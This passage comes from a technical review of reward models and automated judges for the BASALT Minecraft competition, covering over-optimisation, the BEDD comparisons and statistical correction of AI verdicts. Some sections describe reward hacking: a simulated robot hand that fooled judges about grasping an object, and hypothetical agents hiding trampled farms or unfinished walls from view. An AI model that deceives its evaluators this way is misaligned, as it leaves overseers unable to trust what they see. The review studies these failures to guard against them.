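Other researchers keep the comparisons but add information. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains one model on both comparisons and separate scores for several qualities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single reward number with a probability distribution, and shows that Bradley–Terry is a special case. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds the judge's reasons to the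 comparisons. BEDD would suit this approach especially well, because its judges had to justify every verdict in writing.

*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) and *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) skip the reward model and train the policy directly from the comparisons. The second is designed for a small set of judged recordings and a much larger unjudged set, similar to BEDD's 3,049 comparisons and 13,928 demonstrations. Skipping the reward model removes a source of error but produces only one trained agent, whereas other groups can use a shared reward model to train or grade their own agents.

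## What happened when reward models were used on hard-to-specify tasks

Three BASALT teams tried to train agents with a reward model, one in 2021 and two in 2022. The 2021 team dropped the model before submitting, and the 2022 teams finished slightly below an agent that only imitated people. Reward models have improved agents in 3D worlds other than Minecraft.

### Accurate predictions, no better behaviour

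NotYourRL, which placed third in 2021, followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learns from demonstrations and from a reward model trained on pairs of clips. The team had no time to collect human judgements, so a program labelled the pairs by three rules:

1. A clip of a person beats a clip of the agent.
2. A clip of the agent beats a clip of random play.
3. A clip from later in an episode beats one from earlier, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end.

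Shah and colleagues report that the reward model picked the preferred clip more than 80 percent of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team therefore submitted only the network it had trained by imitation. That network got the year's best score on the animal pen task (1.59), so the team's third place is evidence for imitation rather than for the reward model.

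The first two rules produce very easy pairs. Suppose each rule supplied a third of the pairs, and a model got 95 percent of the first two kinds right just from how smoothly the camera moves, and 55 percent of the third. Its overall accuracy would be 82 percent. An agent trained on its rewards would learn to move the camera like a person. But to learn to build a pen, the agent needs a higher reward for closing the last gap in the fence than for leaving it open, and none of the three rules compares two such attempts.

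The third rule can also mislabel clips. If an agent falls into a ravine after a minute and stays there, the rule labels clips from the ravine as better than clips of the walk before the fall. A model that learned only "later is better" would reward the agent for letting time pass.

Shah and colleagues suggest that the good and bad clips were easy to tell apart but contained too little information about the task. They expect real human feedback to work better. This is plausible, but they never tried using human feedback. The learning algorithm may also have been the problem, since an agent can fail to learn in Minecraft even from a good reward.

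### KAIROS and KABasalt

KAIROS had won in 2021 with a system that combined hand-written rules and a few learned parts. For 2022 the team built a new algorithm around live human preferences. It started from VPT, a network that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft, and worked as follows:

1. The agent played, and people compared videos of its attempts while training went on.
2. An extra output on the VPT network learned to predict a reward from these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
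3. Another part of the system learned how good each action was, partly from the demonstrations and partly from the predicted reward.
4. Two penalties kept the policy close to the demonstrations and stopped it from changing too much in one update.

The KABasalt team aimed for a similar design, with imitation first and preference learning afterwards. The table compares both teams with the organisers' baseline, which also started from VPT but only imitated the demonstrations.

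| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |

KAIROS did better than the baseline on caves and houses and worse on the other two tasks. With only about 50 decisive comparisons per agent and task, average gaps of 0.04 and 0.06 are far too small to show that either method helped or hurt.

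KABasalt's result may not be evidence about preference learning. Milani and colleagues describe the team's main contribution as making VPT work with standard reinforcement learning software, and the team was still developing its method after the competition.

Even a large gap between KAIROS and the baseline would not have isolated the effect of KAIROS's reward model, because the two also used different imitation algorithms. The organisers limited human feedback to ten hours across all four tasks. The resulting two and a half hours per task is enough for about 2,250 comparisons at four seconds per short clip, but only 28 at the 5.4 minutes that a BEDD comparison took. Christiano and colleagues had used 5,500 for a single Atari game. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) identifies another obstacle to long plans, which is that VPT agents fine-tuned on the BASALT tasks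 see only a short stretch of the recent past. Even with a good reward, an agent that forgets where it started its fence will struggle to finish it.

GoUp won with scripts for building and trained detectors. Its lead shows that people who know how to build a house in Minecraft can write down the steps, but we can't infer from it how well a reward model could work.

To test the preference reward directly, researchers could train the KAIROS agent with and without it and have judges compare the two versions. At BEDD's average of 5.4 minutes per comparison, judging 100 comparisons on each task would take about 36 hours.

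### Success rates published in 2026

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, give success rates for several BASALT agents, including their own, which they call Mirror.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
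| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Imitation with VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VIPER | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each program's success rate matches a whole number of successes out of eleven, so each program probably had one attempt in each of the eleven published worlds. KAIROS and the imitation agent each found a cave in about three worlds, so KAIROS is again indistinguishable from plain imitation. A single lucky attempt would move either rate by nine percentage points.

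VIPER, the only other agent in the table trained on a learned reward, never succeeded on any task. Its reward comes from a video model that learns what expert play looks like, not from comparisons. The agent gets a higher reward when video of its own play is more probable under that model. Like NotYourRL's first rule, this rewards play that looks human.

Mirror uses no reward. A large video model, trained on Minecraft videos and then on the BASALT demonstrations, generates frames showing how a person would continue from the agent's current view. A second network learns from the agent's own attempts which keys and mouse movements would produce those frames. After five hours of play, Mirror found caves more often than any other program and matched GoUp on waterfalls. Its success comes from the demonstrations, not the comparisons. But Ryu and colleagues found no learned method that could build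 a pen or a house, so the two hardest tasks remain open to any method, including reward models.

### Where reward models improved an agent

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models* (2024), Jelley, Cao and colleagues used a reward model in Bleeding Edge, a team game for the Xbox. Players start on an island and leave it using one of three jump pads. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same pad. They first trained it to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, then 300 selected recordings. After this training, it reached one of the pads in 89 percent of attempts.

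A program compared the agent's attempts and preferred those that reached the chosen pad. When two attempts tied, it preferred the faster one. The reward model reused the agent's network, so it did not have to learn to interpret the screen from scratch. With about 100 comparisons, it predicted more than 90 percent of preferences correctly. When the left pad was the goal, the agent learned to go there consistently within a day of further training, even with the reward model trained on the fewest comparisons.

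This reward model was not much more accurate than NotYourRL's, but its comparisons were between attempts by the same agent and separated the behaviour the researchers wanted from the behaviour they didn't. The agent also already went left fairly often, so it regularly earned the higher reward.

When the right pad was the goal, the same training got the agent there only about 40 percent of the time. Half of its attempts began on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1 percent of the successful trips to the right pad that Jelley and colleagues examined had started on that side. The agent rarely did what the reward model would have rewarded. The researchers solved this by first having the agent imitate the 20 percent of its recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest, then continuing with reinforcement learning.

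Shah and colleagues found a similar gap in the 2021 BASALT baseline, which walked up to waterfalls but typically did not make any, probably because pouring water is a tiny fraction of what people do in the demonstrations. A reward model might score a new waterfall highly, but an agent that almost never pours water would rarely get that score and so would have very little to learn from.

Choosing a jump pad is easy to specify, since a program supplied all the preferences. DeepMind's *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson et al., 2022) describes a harder case, in which agents followed people's conversational instructions in a simulated 3D world. People marked the moments when an agent moved towards its goal or away from it. A reward model trained on these marks improved an agent that had first been trained by imitation, and people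 who then interacted with the new agent also judged it better.

This method resembles NotYourRL's third rule because both compare moments in the same episode. But here a person decided whether the later moment was an improvement, so time spent in a ravine would not count as progress.

### Could BEDD's comparisons train a reward model?

Milani and colleagues suggest using BEDD's comparisons to train reward models. The 2022 competitors could not have done this, because the organisers collected the comparisons to judge the finished agents. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a reward model trained on them. The University of Bath's research portal lists only three citations of Milani and colleagues' paper, though the count is undated.

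Excluding draws, the pool has 521 verdicts on caves, 472 on waterfalls, 510 on animal pens and 411 on houses. Seventeen agents in eleven worlds make at most 187 recordings per task, so judges saw the same recordings repeatedly. If the success rates above are typical, the house recordings offer even less variety, because nearly all the finished houses come from GoUp and the two human experts. A reward model could learn from these comparisons that a house is better than no house, but it would have few examples of one decent house beating another.

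The model could also predict results by recognising the agent rather than assessing what it built. Each agent has its own way of moving, so a network that recognised GoUp's could predict most of GoUp's results from its place in the ranking, without using any information about the houses. A test on randomly chosen comparisons would not reveal this, because the same 17 agents would appear in training and testing. A stricter test would exclude one agent from training, then check the model's predictions for comparisons involving that agent.

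Each verdict also covers a whole attempt, so it doesn't show which steps made that attempt better. *RoDiF* (2026), a method for training robots directly from preferences, assumes that each step of the winning episode is probably better than the matching step of the losing one. Under that assumption, one verdict on two full-length house attempts would become 14,400 judgements about individual steps, many of them wrong.

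But whole episodes also have an advantage over short clips. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people's preferences between short clips fit better with regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible, than with the reward collected. Suppose an agent walks towards a cave in one clip and stands still in another. Neither clip earns any reward because the agent hasn't reached the cave, but a person will prefer the first. Fitting the standard formula to that answer will assign value to walking itself. When two complete attempts start in the same world, the best possible result is the same for both, so the one with more reward also has less regret. BEDD's judges compared attempts of this kind, so the standard formula suits their verdicts better than it suits verdicts on clips.

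Like the written justifications, the detailed questions could make up for some of the missing data. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward model predicts both the reward and people's reasons for each choice. To predict the answers in BEDD about which house fits the village better, a model has to use information about the houses.

Training on related tasks may also help. Iii and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, trained preference models on earlier robot tasks and adapted them to new ones. This reduced the feedback needed in simulation by a factor of 20, and they demonstrated the method on a real robot arm. The reduction would probably be much smaller for BEDD, which has only four tasks, and finding a cave has little in common with building a house. The two village tasks match each other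 better, because both require careful building beside existing houses.

Researchers who want to try any of this could start with the diamond shovel task, which Milani and colleagues included partly to help develop reward models. The task has a real reward function, so a program can supply the comparisons and researchers can check whether the learned reward matches the real one.

### When more training makes the agent worse

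Early in training against a reward model, an agent's behaviour usually improves as its predicted reward rises. With enough training, the agent starts to gain more reward from the model's mistakes than from real improvement, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they could check the true score cheaply at any point. They trained smaller reward models on its answers and then trained language models against the smaller ones. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed this curve:

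true score = *d* × (α − β log *d*)

Here *d* measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how differently two policies behave. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.5, which are only illustrative values.

| Distance *d* | True score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
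| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

The score predicted by the smaller model keeps rising while the true score falls, so a team that watches only the predicted score will not notice when the true score peaks. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had already found the same pattern with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred summaries from lightly trained models to summaries from models trained much more, even though the latter had higher predicted rewards.

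Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. BEDD has 1,914 decisive comparisons across all four tasks. That threshold may not apply to Minecraft, and about 100 comparisons were enough for the jump pads, where the model had a much simpler difference to learn. But judging a house is probably more like judging a piece of writing than noticing which pad an agent used.

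Sometimes the human judges are wrong. In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The people comparing the videos were fooled and rewarded this behavior. The reward model had learned their preferences correctly, so more comparisons of the same videos would have reinforced the error. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

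An agent could fool BASALT judges in a similar way, because they see only what the agent sees. If it were trained on their judgments, it might learn to turn its view away from a farm it has trampled, or to end its tour before showing an unfinished wall.

### Three remedies and their limits

If people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour, they can mark down a new trick soon after it appears. When Ibarz and colleagues instead froze reward models that had worked well and trained new agents against them, the predicted reward rose in some games while the real score stayed poor. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent repeatedly approached a key without picking it up. BEDD is a stored pool and cannot supply fresh comparisons, so a reward model trained on it would be a starting point, and each team would still have to pay for judges during training. Fresh comparisons would not have helped with the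 robot hand until the judges could see what it was doing.

**A penalty for drifting.** Many methods subtract a penalty that grows with the distance between the trained policy and its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not improve the true score at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping training early. Jelley and colleagues found the penalty unnecessary, probably because they trained only the last layer of the agent's network, which already kept it from changing much. In the village house task, if the starting policy never finishes a house, a strong penalty keeps the agent close to that failing behaviour, while a weak one lets it exploit the reward model.

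A team can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use the lowest of their predictions or subtract a penalty when they disagree. An answer that one model overrates then scores low unless the others overrate it too. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested this on language models. The method nearly eliminated over-optimisation when the reward models picked the best of many answers. With reinforcement learning, it only reduced over-optimisation, and preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original language model.

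*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles of reward models did better than single models, but the language models still learned to produce outputs that every member scored too highly, because the members made similar mistakes. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Several reward models built on VPT and trained on the same 187 recordings would share their pretraining and the gaps in their data. If no recording showed an agent hiding a trampled farm, all of the models could give that behavior a high reward.

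## Using automated judges to save human comparisons

A reward model can both train agents and grade them, because the total rewards it gives two recorded attempts also predict which one a person would prefer. Alternatively, a developer can show both videos to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, give it the task description, and ask which agent did better. Either judge could compare a new agent with all 17 agents in BEDD in every test world, for a total of 748 pairs. Human verdicts on that many pairs would cost about $3,640 at BEDD's price.

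Because human judging is slow and expensive, Milani and colleagues propose automated judging, but only for quick feedback during development. They require people for the final evaluation. They don't argue the point at length, but their warning about counting mouse clicks suggests one reason, which is that agents can exploit an automated verdict too. The BASALT tasks also include goals like making a beautiful waterfall, so a program's verdict is useful only if it predicts what people would say.

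### How often automated judges agree with people

An automated judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with one another. *PlaySuite* (2026) reports both rates for 60 videos of AI models playing computer games. Six people and four automated judges rated the model's progress in each video on a five-level scale.

| Who rated the video | How often within one level of a person's rating |
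|---|---|
| Another person | 93.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 77.3% |

The two Qwen models came close to the human rate, while the largest of the four models did worst. But the test is lenient, since two raters picking levels at random would land within one level of each other 52 percent of the time. The human raters didn't agree very closely with each other either. Their Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.624, and adding the smaller Qwen model as a seventh rater lowered it to 0.605.

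*GAMEGO* (2026) provides a human baseline for pairwise verdicts. Six experts played pairs of games that AI agents had built and picked the better one or called a tie. They agreed with one another 82 to 85 percent of the time.

Automated judges did worse than people in *BrowserArena* (2025), which compares agents that carry out tasks on websites. On 25 tasks, GPT-4o matched the human verdict 68 percent of the time and o4-mini 58 percent. GPT-4o's agreement rose to 79 percent when it saw only the written record of the agents' steps, and fell to 48 percent when it saw only the screen recordings, although it reported more confidence with the recordings. The standard error is about nine points, so the rise to 79 percent could be due to chance. Both models are also more than a year old. Still, the weak result from recordings matters for BASALT, where an agent may leave only a recording and a log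 of key presses.

The most encouraging figure comes from Minecraft, where *MCU* (2023) reports that its automated judge agreed with expert players 91.5 percent of the time on average across the qualities it rated. But its test of direct comparisons included only the 236 pairs in which a person had picked a winner, leaving out ties and pairs where both attempts were bad. The test therefore doesn't show how an automated judge would handle draws, which made up 37 percent of the comparisons by BEDD's judges.

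Averaging several ratings from the same automated judge may not reduce its error much. In *SWE-Game* (2026), a vision-language model rated the visual quality of 200 clips from games built by agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.829 with people's, and its average error was 0.103. Repeated ratings of the same clip varied by only about 0.034, so most of the error would probably remain after averaging.

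Automated judges may also see very little of a long video. Jia and colleagues gave theirs eight evenly spaced frames from each AI-generated clip. For a 12-minute attempt at building a house, that would be one frame every 90 seconds, which could easily miss damage to the village. More frames are clearly necessary here, although they take more compute.

Giving the automated judges a checklist of what each clip should show helped more. It raised the rank correlation between their ranking and the human one from 0.754 to 0.872 for videos made from text prompts. BEDD's detailed questions could serve as such a checklist.

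### Judging each pair in both orders

Many automated judges tend to pick whichever item they see first. Jia and colleagues tested 13 judges by showing them every pair in both orders. On videos made from text, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in both orders for 85.3 percent of pairs, but Qwen3.6-27B did so for only 9.9 percent. If a developer always showed such a judge the new agent first, that agent could win most of its comparisons regardless of how well it performed.

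The usual fix is to judge each pair in both orders and count a conflict as a tie. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, using a benchmark of 30 tasks, such as making a slide presentation or an educational animation. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the results of two systems in both orders. A system won if it was chosen both times, and each system got half a win if the choices conflicted. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the totals to get scores.

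Suppose an automated judge picks the better agent 90 percent of the time when that agent comes first and 60 percent when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the better agent wins both orders 54 percent of the time, loses both 4 percent of the time, and ties the other 42 percent. Counting a tie as half a win, its total is 54 + 42/2 = 75 percent, halfway between 90 and 60. A judge that always picked the first video would produce only ties, which favour neither agent but don't show which is better.

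Treating a conflict as a tie works for a Bradley–Terry fit that counts a tie as half a win, but is less suitable for TrueSkill, which treats every draw as evidence of equal skill. Jia and colleagues also split conflicts evenly, but they gave a pair less weight when more of their three automated judges were inconsistent about it.

A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be biased. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, had also planned the work of the top-ranked systems, while the baseline without skills ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone. If the judge favoured results that followed its own plans, swapping the order would not reveal that bias.

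### Correcting the automated verdicts with a human sample

A developer can use an imperfect automated judge without inheriting its bias, as long as people judge a random sample of the same pairs. Statisticians know the method as control variates, and a closely related version as prediction-powered inference. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, apply it to the win rate of one language model against another:

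1. The automated judge gives a verdict on every pair. Call the new agent's average result *f*all, with a win counting as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.
2. People judge *n* pairs drawn at random. Call the new agent's average result with them *h*.
3. Take the automated verdicts on those same *n* pairs, and call their average *f*sample.
4. Compute the corrected win rate:

corrected win rate = *h* − α × (*f*sample − *f*all)

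If α is 1, this equals *f*all + (*h* − *f*sample), the automated result for all pairs plus the average difference between the human and automated results in the sample. Suppose the new agent wins 60 percent of all pairs according to the automated judge. In a sample of 50 pairs, the automated judge gives it 66 percent and people give it 54 percent. The automated rate was 12 points too high in the sample, so the corrected rate is 60 − 12 = 48 percent.

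Using α = 1 relies too heavily on a judge that is often wrong. The error is smallest when α is the covariance of the human and automated verdicts divided by the variance of the automated ones, both estimated from the sample. In this example, if the correlation ρ between the two kinds of verdict is 0.5, α is about 0.53 and the corrected rate is 51 percent. If the automated verdicts were uncorrelated with the human ones, α would be close to zero and the corrected rate would be close to the human average.

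With the best α and unlimited automated verdicts, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² times its value with human labels alone. The *n* human labels then give the same precision as *n*/(1 − ρ²) human labels would alone. The table also gives the agreement rate that corresponds to each correlation when there are no draws and both agents win about equally often.

| Correlation ρ | Agreement with people | What 100 human labels are worth |
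|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 110 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 196 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 526 |

An automated judge that agrees with people 75 percent of the time saves only a quarter of the human labels. Human disagreement also limits the gain. If two people agree on 83 percent of such pairs, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.66. Even an ideal judge, which knew exactly what share of people would prefer each agent, could not be sure which one a particular person would prefer. Its ρ² would be 0.66, so 100 human labels combined with its verdicts would be as informative as at most about 290 human labels alone.

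The correlation must also be measured on the matches the developer cares about. An automated judge could achieve a high correlation over the whole BEDD pool just by ranking human experts above the random agent, and still do no better than chance when comparing a new agent with GoUp.

BEDD's fixed recordings reduce the gain further, because automated verdicts are not unlimited there. A new agent has 187 possible pairs per task, one for each old agent in each world. With *N* pairs in total, *n* labels are worth

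1 / ((1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*)

For 90 labels and ρ = 0.7, this gives about 121, compared with 176 if *N* were unlimited. The formula treats the pairs as independent, which is optimistic when they all involve the same eleven recordings of the new agent.

### Measured savings

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 33,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. Using GPT-4 as the automated judge saved an average of 12.2 percent of the human labels across pairs of models with at least 100 votes. A much smaller reward model, Skywork-8B, saved 8.3 percent before fine-tuning and 24.8 percent after fine-tuning on other Arena votes. The 24.8 percent saving corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. On a second collection of votes, MT Bench, the best saving was only 12.6 percent. Win rates estimated from the automated verdicts alone were far off, even with GPT-4. More automated verdicts would not have helped,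 because they repeat the same bias.

A developer can predict the saving before paying for a full evaluation by estimating ρ from a small number of human labels. Zhou and colleagues found that ρ² matched the saving they observed almost perfectly.

Rankings need the same correction for many pairs at once. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combined a small set of human comparisons with a large automated set to give each model a range of possible ranks, without assuming anything about how well the two sets agree. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to sites that choose pairs adaptively. It weights the human corrections by inverse probability, as Chatbot Arena did with its votes, and then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the corrected results.

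They ranked ten language models using 10,000 simulated human votes and automated verdicts on 30,000 further requests. The mean squared error of the scores was 35.6 percent lower than with the votes alone, an improvement that would otherwise have taken roughly 55 percent more votes. The method also identified the best model with statistical confidence in 74 percent of trials, up from 52 percent. Intervals based only on automated verdicts were supposed to contain the true difference between two models 90 percent of the time, but for at least one pair they practically never did.

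These gains may be smaller with real voters. The "human" votes were based on a reward model's scores. The higher-scoring answer won, and close scores counted as a tie. Unlike people's votes, these never changed when the same two answers were compared again.

Sargent and colleagues also used a good automated judge to show expensive models less often without losing precision. In a simulation with four models, this cut the cost of running the models by 52.6 percent with a perfect automated judge, 14.3 percent with a mediocre one and 0.2 percent with a useless one. Human votes are still needed, because the researchers prove that if the chance of showing people a given pair shrinks to zero, no well-behaved method can estimate that pair's win rate with the usual precision. This is because people's answers are partly unpredictable.

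### When the new agent is unlike the old ones

An automated judge fitted to a pool of agents has learned what good and bad attempts looked like among those agents. If most of the old agents that dug near houses were wrecking the village, the judge may mark down a new agent that digs to level the ground before it builds. It could also overrate an agent that moves as smoothly as the human experts but never finishes a wall.

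Some evidence suggests that automated judges can assess competitors they were not trained on. For each of the 20 models in their Arena data, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on votes among the other 19 and tested it on matches involving the one left out. The 24.8 percent saving comes from this test. But chat models from the same period write in fairly similar ways, while a new Minecraft agent may work quite differently from any agent in a pool from 2022.

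Jia and colleagues also had automated judges add five video generators to a ranking of 15, comparing each new one with only five or ten anchors. The resulting order had a rank correlation above 0.8 with the order from all possible comparisons. That figure covers all 20 generators, including the 15 that the automated judges had already compared in full, so it is weaker evidence than it seems for placing new generators with so few comparisons.

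The human sample protects against misjudging a new agent only if it comes from that agent's own matches. Suppose the automated judge is right on average over BEDD's 3,049 stored comparisons but underestimates the new agent's win rate by 15 points. A developer who measures the average error on the stored comparisons will find none, so the estimate will stay 15 points too low, and the large number of comparisons will make it look very precise. The stored comparisons are useful for training the judge, but they can't reveal its error on a new agent.

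The danger is greatest when the same reward model is used to train the new agent and then to rank it. Because of over-optimisation, a high score from that model is not evidence of quality, and another reward model trained on the same recordings may share its mistakes. If people judged a random sample of the agent's matches, the corrected win rate would still be right on average. But using the model would probably save few human labels, because it would rate nearly all the agent's attempts highly, and its scores would barely help predict which ones people prefer.

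The sample should therefore be drawn at random from the new agent's pairs and include all four tasks, all eleven worlds and every anchor that the automated judge uses. The judge may be reliable for caves and wrong about houses, or may misjudge the agent only against strong opponents. Ten pairs drawn at random from one task's 187 would miss any given world nearly 40 percent of the time, so it is better to draw some from each world. The sample must also include pairs on which the judge was confident, because checking only the doubtful pairs would miss any trick that makes the judge confidently prefer the agent. The agent needs a fresh sample after further training, since it may have learned new behaviour.

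If an automated judge agrees with people on 75 percent of pairs, about 80 human verdicts give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15-point error in the new agent's win rate. Those verdicts would cost about $390 per task and are nearly as many comparisons as the average BEDD agent received, so the automated judge saves little in a single final evaluation. It saves much more while a team is choosing among dozens of versions of an agent, provided that people recheck the judge whenever the agent's behaviour changes noticeably.
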